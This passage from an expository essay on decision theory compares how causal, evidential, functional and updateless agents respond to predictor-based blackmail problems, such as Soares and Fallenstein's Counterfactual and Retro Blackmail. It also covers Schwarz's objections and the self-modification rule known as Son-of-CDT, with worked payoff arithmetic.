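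MacAskill's predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, so a CDT agent can apply the simulation argument, but the argument can support either choice. If the agent expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, and it is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would mean risking an even chance of death to save $100, so it stays with Right. If it expects to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb. An agent that does see one should then be almost certain that it is the simulation, so it stays with Left.

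### Schmied's general commitment

Schmied suggests keeping the policy but no longer calling it rational. On this proposal, people should make a "great commitment" now, before any predictor appears, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Schmied's version of Bomb, Right contains glitter that takes hours to clean up. The agent weeps, reaches for Right, finds that it can't betray its past self, and takes Left. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how to make one's future self usefully irrational. The great commitment is much like Parfit's drug, except that a single dose would cover all occasions.

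Schmied offers this mainly to make FDT's recommendations easier to accept, and doesn't ultimately believe it. Schmied writes in footnotes that nobody can really avoid the metaphysical questions, and that the people who call these choices rational are closer to the truth. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, objected that it is too early to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational, because a better account of rationality might allow them to do what is rational at all times.

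The great commitment is an ordinary precommitment when the predictor studies the agent after the agent has made the commitment. But it can't explain why someone who first hears of it in front of the boxes should act as if he had made it years ago. The successor in Arbital's *Son of CDT* has the same limitation with predictors who examined the original agent.

How firmly such a commitment holds is also unclear. Jan Betley suggested to Carlsmith that an agent who has really committed makes no further decision, and so can't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Carlsmith agreed for commitments that literally remove the choice, but pointed out that keeping a promise is usually still a choice. Schmied's commitment is a psychological attachment, which makes it more like a promise. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it with a bomb in front of them. The predictor has to answer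 that question too, and if it expects the agent to break the commitment, it will predict Right.

The content of the commitment is also vague, since Schmied leaves the details for later. Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge" shows why they might be hard to fill in. A demon works out what each person would do in the original Newcomb problem and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for the two-boxers. Everyone should take both boxes when facing this demon, but people disposed to one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. So whether it would be good to have committed to one-boxing depends on which predictors one is likely to meet. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people reward a trustworthy character far more often than they punish it. That seems true of everyday life, but it doesn't help much when the predictor is long dead.

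### Threatening to prove the predictor wrong

An agent might try to pressure the predictor by threatening its reputation. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will take. The agent vows to take both if it sees the million and only the second box if it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every forecast about this agent would be wrong, so the problem can't assume that the predictor is accurate. A predictor that cared about its record would have reason to avoid such agents.

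The trick fails if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as in the version MacDermott and colleagues use. The predictor correctly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, and leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, without damaging the predictor's record. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010, which is less than the $11,000 that ordinary two-boxers average.

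When the second box is opaque, the agent can't see which prediction it has to contradict. It can vow to do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, but the predictor will still have foreseen its choice 99 times in 100. The vow succeeds one time in 100, as often as the predictor is wrong about people who make no vow.

The same applies to a blackmailer who is proud of his forecasts. Suppose that one in a hundred of the people he expects to pay refuses. With G = 20 and C = 5, he expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 5 = 19.75 from making a threat. A target's vow to prove him wrong would deter him only if a spoiled record were worse for him than losing 1,975. For the vow to be a stronger deterrent, the target has to be harder to predict, for example by tossing a coin. (Nozick ruled this out in his own problem by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes.) If the target pays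 on heads and refuses on tails, the blackmailer is wrong half the time, and he won't make the threat if a spoiled record would be worse for him than losing 15.

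## Blackmail by someone who has read the victim's program

A vow to prove the predictor wrong is little use against a blackmailer who can read how his victim makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a blackmailer in their Counterfactual Blackmail problem. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and skill at predicting AI systems, gets hold of its source code. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it from activating.

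If the researcher releases the virus, he sends the agent proof of the release and asks for the money. He is very risk-averse, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein assume that he predicts perfectly once he has the code.

Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, this one can't back down after a refusal, because the virus will activate whether or not he still wants it to. The agent therefore has no reason to hope that he is bluffing. But he has also put $150 million of his own money at risk, so he reads the agent's code first.

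The snapshot here is the copy of the source code, and the targeting decision is whether to release the virus. The agent cannot rewrite itself between the two, though it can in a harder version of the problem, so late binding is impossible and the agent can only act as if it were committed.

### Why CDT pays and would rather have been bound

The researcher contacts the agent after releasing the virus. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. A CDT agent pays because its choice can't undo the release. An EDT agent also pays, since it already knows about the virus and refusing would only be evidence of a bigger loss. The researcher can predict this from the agent's code, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

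Before the researcher copied its code, the same CDT agent would gladly have bound itself to refuse. A commitment made then would have caused him to find, when he read the program, that the agent would refuse, and this would have saved the agent $100 million. An agent that was sure of meeting him should have been willing to spend almost that much on binding itself, and one that put the chance at 1% should have been willing to spend up to $1 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT also recommends building agents that refuse. So a designer and an agent who both follow CDT and want the same outcome disagree about what the agent should do when the demand arrives.

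An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked at the start. If its policy is to pay, the researcher attacks and it loses $100 million, but if its policy is to refuse, he leaves it alone and it loses nothing. It therefore chooses to refuse, and still refuses when it sees the virus. Soares and Fallenstein admit that this may seem strange, but explain that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really looking at the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

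An FDT agent refuses as well, since it supposes that the researcher would have forecast the refusal and kept the virus to himself.

Neither agent took a binding step, but both get the protection of a precommitment because the researcher has read the code that leads them to refuse. With the whole program, the researcher can follow each agent's deliberation to its end. Cassandra only asked what her contestant studied, so she couldn't have known about a last-minute change of mind.

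A CDT agent might also refuse if it suspects that it is a simulation run by the researcher. Suppose it expects to pay and thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation. If it is, refusing saves the real agent $100 million, and if it isn't, refusing costs $50 million. On average, refusing gains $25 million. This reasoning leads to the choice FDT recommends, whereas in Bomb it led a CDT agent to do the opposite. As in Newcomb's problem, the argument fails if the researcher forecasts without running the program, for example by proving a theorem about it.

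### How sure the researcher has to be

Suppose the researcher is risk-neutral and doesn't insist on near-certainty. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so the capitulation threshold is

150 / (100 + 150) = 0.6.

If he thinks the chance of payment is 0.7, he expects to gain $25 million and releases the virus. If he thinks the chance is 0.5, he expects to lose $25 million and doesn't release the virus.

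The threshold is much higher than the 0.2 of the earlier threat game because the virus does so much damage to the man who wrote it. He could lower the threshold by asking for more money, but only to 0.5, because a CDT agent won't pay more than the $150 million it would lose by refusing. If he asked for only $10 million, he would need to be about 94% sure of getting it.

### When the researcher makes mistakes

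Now suppose the researcher mistakes a fraction e of refusers for payers, and the same fraction of payers for refusers, and releases the virus whenever he forecasts payment. A refuser then faces the virus only when he is wrong about it, and loses 150e on average, in millions of dollars. A payer faces the virus whenever he is right, and loses 100(1 − e). Refusing is the better policy when

150e < 100(1 − e), or e < 0.4.

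| Error rate | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.5 million | $99 million |
| 10% | $15 million | $90 million |
| 40% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $75 million | $50 million |

So refusing is still worthwhile even if the researcher is a rather poor judge of programs. But if his forecasts are only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, the agent's policy has no effect on whether he attacks, and the agent should choose whichever response to an attack leaves it better off.

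These figures assume that the researcher acts on every forecast of payment, which a sensible researcher wouldn't do if he knew that payers were rare. Suppose that his error rate is 10% and one agent in seven is a payer. Of every 70 agents, he correctly identifies nine of the ten payers and mistakes six of the 60 refusers for payers. His forecasts of payment are then right nine times out of 15, which is exactly the threshold of 0.6. If payers are any rarer, he does better to ignore his forecasts and attack nobody. Refusers are then safe even from his mistakes, and the few payers are safe too because so many others refuse.

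### A smaller demand and a bigger threat

Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the problem into one they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it herself.

The structure is the same as before, but the demand is now a thousandth of the damage. The blackmailer's threshold is therefore about 0.999, and she can hardly afford any refusals at all. The agent can't afford many of her mistakes either. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she always recognises payers but has a 0.09% chance of mistaking a refuser for one. Payers then lose $1,000 each time, while refusers lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. Above an error rate of 0.1%,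 it pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, but a refuser would lose only $110 at that rate, so this looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

Suppose a victim who pays loses D, and one who refuses and faces the threat loses L. If the predictor errs at the same rate e in both directions, refusing is the better policy when e is below D/(D + L). This threshold is 0.4 for the virus and just under 0.001 for the incriminating information. When the demand is small compared with the threatened loss, refusing is therefore better only if the predictor is very rarely wrong.

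A refuser who receives the blackmail letter can infer that the blackmailer made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it should refuse anyway, and lose $1,000,000 when it could have lost $1,000. This sounds perverse, but an exception for letters sent in error would cover every letter a refuser receives. An agent that made the exception would pay whenever it got a letter, so the blackmailer would have been right to expect payment.

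Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the agent is ignoring the letter. The agent learns from the letter which output of its decision procedure is at issue, the one for when a letter has arrived. The agent then compares a world where that output is "pay" and the blackmailer nearly always sends the letter with a world where it is "refuse" and she hardly ever does.

### Is refusing rational once the threat has arrived?

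The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this advice insane. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion and can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not work as a signal to anyone else. FDT recommends refusing because a person who refuses probably wouldn't have received the threat. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since the threat has already arrived and the victim can no longer avoid it.

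He grants that a disposition to refuse can be good. An engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should take into account that known refusers attract fewer threats. But he thinks this doesn't make the refusal itself rational, any more than it would be rational to carry out some other harmful act just because the disposition to do it had once been useful.

Setting the demand at $1 makes Schwarz's objection vivid but limits how often it applies. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so FDT gives the same verdict as Schwarz for real blackmailers: the victim should pay the dollar. A commenter on his post made much the same point. Schwarz replied that one can still imagine a fallible blackmailer who is accurate enough for FDT to recommend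 refusing. He is right, and that is enough for an objection in principle.

Heighn, in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the comparison is irrelevant because FDT agents never end up in this situation. But Schwarz's blackmailer is fallible, so a few refusers do receive threats, and they end up much worse off than people who pay. The reply would be good if the blackmailer were infallible, because an agent certain to refuse could then never receive a threat, and a story in which it received one would contradict itself.

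*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* later replied to the case of the fallible blackmailer by weighing probabilities. If the chance of error is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. The reply also argues that the victim first makes the decision in the blackmailer's head, when the blackmailer works out what the victim will do. Another defender of FDT, the LessWrong user dxu, went further and argued that someone who seems to be facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

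The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whom to include in the average. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusers lose $900 on average if we count everyone the blackmailer thinks about threatening, and $1,000,000 if we count only those holding a letter. A commenter on Heighn's post quoted Caspar Oesterheld's view that decision theorists have no agreed measure of performance, and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Heighn replied, discussing a different problem, that the payoffs are the measure. But the payoffs are the same under both ways of counting, so we can't use them to choose between the two. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

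Deterrence depends mainly on which of these arguments the victim will find convincing when it decides whether to pay. If the victim reasons like Schwarz, a researcher who reads its code will see that it pays. He will see the same if the victim endorses FDT in general but abandons it when $150 million is at stake.

### Pride and self-punishment

Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If a victim is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in, CDT tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Heighn objects that this replaces the problem with a different one, and notes that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. This is fair as a defence of FDT, since the original problem specifies what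 the victim wants, but a designer who is worried about blackmail doesn't have to keep the original problem.

In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) considers an agent that can make any outcome worse for itself, but not better. It could do this by coming to want the outcome less, for example, or by building a robot that zaps it painfully if it ever gives in. Pruss gives the agent this power because an agent that only adopts a policy of refusing can drop the policy when the threat arrives, and would have good reason to.

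In the virus example, the penalty for paying has to be worth more than $50 million. A $60 million penalty makes paying cost $160 million, so the agent prefers to refuse and lose $150 million. It can't remove the penalty later. It could make itself pay by attaching a large enough penalty to refusing, but it has no reason to, because it would then lose $160 million. The commitment therefore holds under plain CDT, without relying on what the agent would have liked to do earlier.

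Like any other commitment, pride or a robot helps only if the researcher takes it into account when predicting what the agent will do. Otherwise the agent still faces the virus, and has made paying worse for itself.

### Giving in some of the time

A target only has to keep its chance of paying below the threshold, so it can give in to some threats. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, proposes giving in with a probability just below that threshold.

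The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer makes slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better by offering $5. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

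In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent could pay with a probability of 0.59. The researcher would then expect to gain $59 million from payments and lose $61.5 million from refusals, so he would stay away, just as he would if the agent always refused. If he attacked by mistake, the agent would lose $120.5 million on average, about a fifth less than the $150 million it would lose by always refusing.

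All of this depends on the researcher knowing the probability that the agent will pay but being unable to predict its actual choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes mixed-strategy simulation, in which the simulator learns the probabilities with which a program will act, from pure-strategy simulation, in which it learns the action. If the agent's "random" choice comes from a formula in its code, the researcher can compute the result in advance and release the virus in exactly the 59% of cases in which the agent is going to pay. The agent then loses $59 million on average, when it could have lost nothing by always refusing.

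The outcome also depends on how the researcher uses the probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor for Newcomb's problem that reads an agent's probability p of taking one box but produces a yes-or-no forecast. With accuracy α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A researcher who forecasts this way with 90% accuracy, facing an agent that pays with probability 0.59, would forecast payment about 57% of the time. If he attacked whenever he forecast payment, the agent would lose about $69 million on average, against $15 million for a consistent refuser. The researcher would also lose money on these attacks.

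Or the researcher might be unable to read the probability and have to estimate it by running the program many times. If he runs it 100 times, an agent that pays with probability 0.59 will pay in more than 60 runs about four times in ten, and he will conclude that it is worth attacking. An agent that pays half the time will pay in more than 60 runs only about one time in 50. Its average loss from an attack is $125 million, only $4.5 million more than the first agent's, so an agent gives up little by staying well below the threshold.

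The agent might also be wrong about the threshold. If the virus would cost the researcher only $120 million, the threshold is about 0.55, and he can expect to make almost $10 million by attacking an agent that pays with probability 0.59. Samin advises refusing outright when one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise choosing a probability low enough to be safe whatever those payoffs turn out to be.

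Commenters on Samin's post found a further weakness when the other side can try again. In the ultimatum game, a proposer can open with a greedy offer, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer a fair split if it is rejected. A blackmailer can similarly repeat the demand. If the agent rolls its dice afresh after each message, two messages raise the chance of payment from 0.59 to 0.83, well above the threshold. To avoid this, the agent has to roll once and keep the result. Another commenter argued that the threatener can adopt a fixed policy of his own, which would also be a problem for agents that consistently refuse.

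No probability of refusal will deter someone who loses nothing by carrying out the threat. One commenter gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would do this to get its money back, whatever it had predicted about the owner, so the owner should pay.

### A letter about a scandal

A demand for money can also concern a harm that the sender has nothing to do with. Soares and Fallenstein call their example Evidential Blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares call their version, which involves termites, XOR Blackmail. ("XOR" is the logical operation "exactly one of the two".)

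The trading agent hears rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, and perfectly predicts from the agent's source code whether it would pay him $100 million if it received a certain letter. He sends the letter if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't pay. He explains this rule in the letter and asks for the money, without revealing which of the two cases holds.

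| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter, pays $100 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Letter, loses $150 million | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, it will avoid a scandal and lose $100 million, whereas if it refuses, it will face a scandal and lose $150 million. Paying is better news, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it does so even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it will pay.

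Agents that pay lose 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. A payer receives the letter in 99.6% of cases and a refuser in 0.4%. Becoming a refuser therefore makes the letter rare, and terrible news when it does come, but it doesn't change the chance that the head of the company has done something scandalous.

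CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, for different reasons. A CDT agent sees that paying can't prevent the scandal. An FDT agent thinks that its choice affects whether the researcher sends the letter, but not whether there is a scandal, so paying would waste $100 million. If an EDT agent could choose its policy before any letter came, it would refuse too, because at that point its policy is no evidence about the scandal. Committing then, or acting later as if it had, would save it $99.6 million on average. The commitment only prevents a useless payment here, whereas in Counterfactual Blackmail it keeps the virus off the market.

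The trick also works only if the researcher predicts extremely accurately. Suppose he misjudges 1% of agents in each direction. Scandals are so rare that most of the letters he sends to refusers are then mistakes, and a refuser who gets one has only a 28% chance of a scandal. Refusing costs an expected $43 million, less than the $100 million he is asking for, so even an EDT agent refuses. Such an agent pays only if his error rate is below about 0.2%.

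## Blackmail based on an old copy of the victim's program

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the trading agent couldn't change itself between the moment the researcher took its source code and the moment he decided about the virus. Soares and Fallenstein give it that chance in a harder version, which they call Retro Blackmail. The sums are the same: the virus costs each side $150 million, and only a payment of $100 million can stop it. Events run in this order:

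1. The researcher gets hold of the agent's original program.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, has an opportunity to modify itself. It could make itself incapable of paying, for example.
3. The researcher decides whether to release the virus. He has only the old program to go on, but he knows about the opportunity and has to allow for it in his forecast.
4. If he releases the virus, the agent receives his demand and either pays or refuses.

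The researcher is a foreseeing predictor. He has to work out from the old program whether the agent will bind itself at step 2, and how it will respond to a demand if it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should clearly bind itself, because the researcher could then deduce from the original program that it would do so, and he would keep the virus to himself. But an agent that follows CDT won't bind itself.

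### Why a causal agent declines

The CDT agent thinks of the agent in the researcher's forecast as a separate individual, a copy whose choices are independent of its own. The copy will either bind itself or not, and nothing the real agent does at step 2 can reach it. So the agent sees four possible outcomes, here in millions of dollars:

| | The copy binds itself, so the researcher stays away | The copy doesn't, so he releases the virus |
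|---|---|---|
| The real agent binds itself | 0 | −150 |
| The real agent doesn't | 0 | −100 |

If the copy binds itself, the real agent's choice makes no difference. If the copy doesn't, binding costs the real agent an extra $50 million. Binding can therefore only hurt the agent, so it declines. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the old program, releases the virus and collects his money.

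The agent might even pay to avoid the modification. Suppose somebody is about to install it as a patch, and the agent thinks there is a probability r that its copy will not receive the patch. The patch then costs the agent $50r million on average, so it will pay up to that amount to stop the installation. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein put the sum at $49 million for an agent that is certain its copy avoids the patch. After also paying the researcher, this agent has lost $149 million. It would have lost nothing if the researcher had foreseen that it would accept the patch.

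At the other extreme, if an agent is certain that its copy binds itself, CDT allows the agent to do the same, since it loses nothing either way. But the slightest doubt about the copy, or a one-dollar fee for binding itself, would lead it not to, and the researcher would foresee that too.

Having the opportunity earlier doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would decline to modify itself even before the researcher had the code, as long as the code he was going to get was the original version. Suppose the agent's makers keep a backup from Monday, the agent gets its chance to modify itself on Wednesday, and the researcher steals the backup on Friday. A modification on Wednesday won't change Monday's backup, even though it comes before the theft. So in the timeline of the threat game, the predictor's information dates from when the copy was made, regardless of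 when the predictor obtains it. If the researcher has the agent's very first program, any modification the agent makes comes too late to affect that copy.

On Wednesday, the CDT agent could still destroy the backup. If it was sure of the theft, it would spend almost $100 million to do so, because this would causally affect what the researcher could learn. But it won't take the cheaper option of binding itself. Neither will the updateless variant of CDT, since its policy can't affect a program that is older than the choice.

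### An agent that expects its copy to agree

Soares and Fallenstein would like to be able to build an agent that reasons differently. This agent notices that its copy is considering the same question in the same way, and so will come to the same conclusion. If it binds itself, the copy does too, and anyone studying the original program will see that a threat is useless. The agent therefore binds itself, because if it didn't, the copy wouldn't either, and the researcher would attack.

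If the predictor is perfect, the real agent and its copy either both bind themselves or both fail to, so two of the four outcomes in the table never happen. On this view, the agent is choosing between losing nothing and losing $100 million, and the CDT agent goes wrong by giving weight to impossible combinations. A causal decision theorist would answer that the table states what would follow if the agent departed from the forecast, and that one can ask this even when the forecast is certain to be right.

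An FDT agent reasons in the second way, but it hardly needs the modification, because it would refuse to pay anyway, and the researcher can see this in the old program too. Late binding is much more useful to an EDT agent, which would otherwise pay when the demand came. If it hasn't yet seen a virus and isn't already sure what it will do, binding itself would be evidence of a favorable forecast, so it does.

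A CDT agent may commit itself too if it suspects that it is the researcher's simulation, because its choice would then cause the prediction. Cooper and colleagues make a similar argument about Newcomb's problem.

### What a CDT agent turns itself into

A CDT agent will modify itself if it expects this to cause a better outcome. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself a cooperator, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it declines and defects, because although its goals are the same, the change would no longer affect the copy.

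A CDT agent that rewrites itself will therefore adopt the rule of doing, from then on, whatever it would have been best to commit to at the moment of rewriting, judging by what the commitment would have caused. Decision theorists often call an agent with this rule Son-of-CDT. It does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewriting, but as badly as before in those that began earlier.

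Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the rule with times of day, as Yudkowsky has also done in online discussions. An agent that has always followed CDT becomes able to rewrite itself at seven in the morning. At nine, a predictor presents it with Newcomb's problem. The rewritten agent takes one box if the predictor scanned it at eight, but both boxes if the predictor scanned it at six. The predictor is just as well informed when it scans at six, because it foresees the rewriting and expects exactly the program that the agent is running at nine. Similarly, the rewritten agent cooperates with a clone made after seven but defects against one made at six, even though the older clone has since rewritten itself in the same way.

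The hour is shorthand for where the information came from. Suppose two blackmailers hold identical printouts of the agent's new program. One copied it from the agent at eight. The other had only the six o'clock version and worked out from it what the agent would become. If Son-of-CDT knows how each got his printout, it refuses to pay the first and pays the second. An old backup is therefore more useful to a blackmailer than a current copy. According to Arbital's entry on Son-of-CDT, any agents that Son-of-CDT creates will treat the same moment as special, so they inherit the weakness.

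Soares and Fallenstein use the problem to answer the suggestion that an AI system's designers can leave decision theory to the system because a capable system will correct its own mistakes. A system that started with CDT would correct only some of its mistakes. Its designers are in a better position because they write the original program and so causally influence any copy of it.

Arbital's introduction also argues that CDT is inconsistent. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes the second box. After the prediction, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. Economists usually consider this sort of predictable reversal a sign of irrationality.

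Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends CDT against a related charge, using a puzzle from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent first plays a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent then bets on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's preferred form of CDT takes the choices one at a time and recommends one-boxing, then betting that the forecast was right, for a total of $125. But if the predictor forecast one-boxing, the agent would have made $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong.

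Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once. While choosing a box, it knows how it will bet later, and when it bets, it has already chosen a box. It has no reason to act differently just because there is a better combination that it can't bring about. The same reply works for Retro Blackmail if the agent controls whether it binds itself but not whether the researcher foresaw it. This makes CDT's advice look less confused than the story of the assistant suggests. But someone who thinks that the agent controls the forecast through its copy won't accept that it can't bring about the better combination.

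### Would it really write the exception?

Some people doubt that a CDT agent would make an exception for old snapshots. In a LessWrong argument about the seven o'clock example, one participant pointed out that a predictor who examines the agent at 6:59 already knows how it will rewrite itself at seven. If the new program always takes one box, the predictor will have filled the box. So the agent seems to have no motive to add a clause telling it to take both boxes when the prediction is old.

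Yudkowsky answers that CDT agents don't calculate like this. At seven, the agent treats anything that depends on the 6:59 examination as settled, so it expects the clause to earn it an extra $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. An agent that thought "the predictor knows what I am about to write" would have taken one box from the beginning and wouldn't have needed rewriting.

Another version of the doubt concerns a CDT agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and can hand over control to a successor. The agent should presumably pick the successor that will make the most paperclips, and a successor without the exception would win more resources. The person who proposed this later conceded that they had assumed the predictor would revise its forecast once the successor existed. That would make it a watching predictor, which gives a CDT agent an ordinary causal reason to leave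 out the exception.

Yudkowsky seems to be right about an agent that can write any program it likes. But standard CDT doesn't include a theory of self-modification, and the answer changes if the agent has fewer options. Suppose it must either stay as it is or adopt FDT completely, and it expects to face Newcomb's problem twice, once with a predictor who scans it after seven and once with a predictor who scanned it before. It calculates that adopting FDT will gain it about $1 million with the later predictor and lose it $1,000 with the earlier one. So it adopts FDT, and if the earlier predictor foresaw this, it gets the million both times. If it had been able to write any program, it would have made an exception for the earlier predictor and ended up with less money.

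The temptation is stronger with blackmail. Refusing would cost the agent an extra $50 million, so if it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone with an old copy will release the virus, the exception looks worth up to 1% of that, or $500,000.

Another objection is that Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, because the best program to become depends on who else is around. If a powerful being rewarded agents for choosing whichever option came first in the alphabet, a CDT agent that expected to meet it would rewrite itself to choose that way. The objection is correct, so the seven o'clock rule holds only where others respond to what an agent does or would do, not to how its program chooses it. Retro Blackmail meets this condition because the researcher cares only whether he will get his money.

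A critic of Yudkowsky has also asked how an adversary could tell which agents are descended from CDT, since almost any agent might owe its existence to some earlier one. This might be a serious problem for an adversary who wanted to exploit all of CDT's descendants. But the researcher doesn't need to trace an agent's descent, because he has the ancestor's program and can work out what it will produce.

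### The arithmetic of late binding

Everything so far assumes that the researcher foresees any modification. Suppose he overlooks step 2 and judges the old program as if it were still running. He expects it to pay, so he releases the virus. An agent that has since bound itself not to pay now loses $150 million, when it could have limited its loss to $100 million. The researcher also loses $150 million, so he has a strong incentive to consider step 2, but that doesn't help the agent if he overlooked it.

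Most real predictors would fall somewhere between these two. Let q be the chance that the researcher foresees the binding and stays away, and assume that he always attacks an agent that hasn't bound itself. If his forecast depends on the agent's choice, an agent that binds itself loses 150(1 − q) on average, in millions of dollars, and an agent that doesn't loses 100. Binding is the better option when

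150(1 − q) < 100, or q > 1/3.

If q is 0.5, the bound agent loses $75 million on average. If q is 0.2, it loses $120 million on average and would have done better not to bind itself.

The threshold for foresight is only one in three because the researcher demands so much money. If a target who has received the threat loses D by paying and L by refusing, binding is better when q is above 1 − D/L. In the threat game at the beginning, where the target loses 20 by paying and 100 by refusing, q has to be above 0.8. In Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is a thousandth of the damage, q has to be above 0.999.

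This is a problem for a man who puts his savings into a trust after his blackmailer has spent months studying him. Foreseeing that he will visit a lawyer in June and sign a particular deed is much harder than judging that he is likely to give in, and few blackmailers could do it four times out of five. If he keeps the trust secret, he probably makes his position worse. He would do far better to send the blackmailer a copy of the deed while the blackmailer is still deciding. A CDT agent would agree, because the copy could change the blackmailer's mind.

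The calculation with q sets the probability of an attack at 1 − q if the agent binds itself and at 1 if it doesn't. A CDT agent rejects this because binding itself now can't affect a, the probability that the researcher's study of the old program leads him to release the virus. It uses the same a for both options, so it expects to lose 150a if it is bound and 100a if it isn't, which makes binding worse by 50a whenever a is above zero. FDT allows the two probabilities to differ when the forecast comes from running the agent's own decision procedure, and EDT allows it whenever the choice is evidence about the forecast. Under CDT, a more accurate researcher makes an agent that expects to stay unbound surer that he will attack, but doesn't make binding more attractive.

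The assumption that the researcher attacks every unbound agent also matters. Suppose he sometimes expects a modification that never comes, so that an unbound agent has a probability u of being left in peace. Its average loss falls to 100(1 − u), and binding is better only when

q > 1/3 + 2u/3.

If u is 0.1, q has to be above 0.4. If u equals q, the condition can't hold for any q below 1. Suppose a researcher knows only that half of all trading programs modify themselves, and tosses a coin to decide what to expect from each one. He foresees half of all bindings, but he also expects binding from half of the agents that stay unbound. The agent gains nothing from binding itself unless the researcher can tell agents that bind themselves from those that don't.

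A researcher who can't tell whether an agent has bound itself may still decide not to attack. Even a risk-neutral researcher needs a chance of payment above 0.6, so he won't attack an agent that he thinks is at least 40% likely to have bound itself. The researcher in the original problem is risk-averse, so less doubt would deter him. But his doubt protects the agent whether or not it binds itself, so it gives the agent no reason to bind itself.

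### How much of the agent the old copy contains

For a foreseeing predictor, q depends on how much the old program already determines what the agent will do at step 2. Soares discussed a general form of this question with Carlsmith, in response to Carlsmith's essay on controlling the past. Soares argued that nobody can control anything before their earliest instantiation, meaning the first time anything runs the computation they consist of. If a predictor simulates someone in full on Monday, that person is instantiated on Monday and can control what the predictor does on Tuesday as a result of the simulation, but not what happened on Sunday.

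Hardly any predictor will simulate a whole person, so Soares imagines a predictor that can tell whether you will take one box but not what you would draw if given a pencil. It has run only the small part of you that makes simple decisions, and that part may exist in many other places and at much earlier times. Soares therefore prefers to say that the decision algorithm controls the prediction, rather than he himself, because he is a much longer calculation that includes the algorithm.
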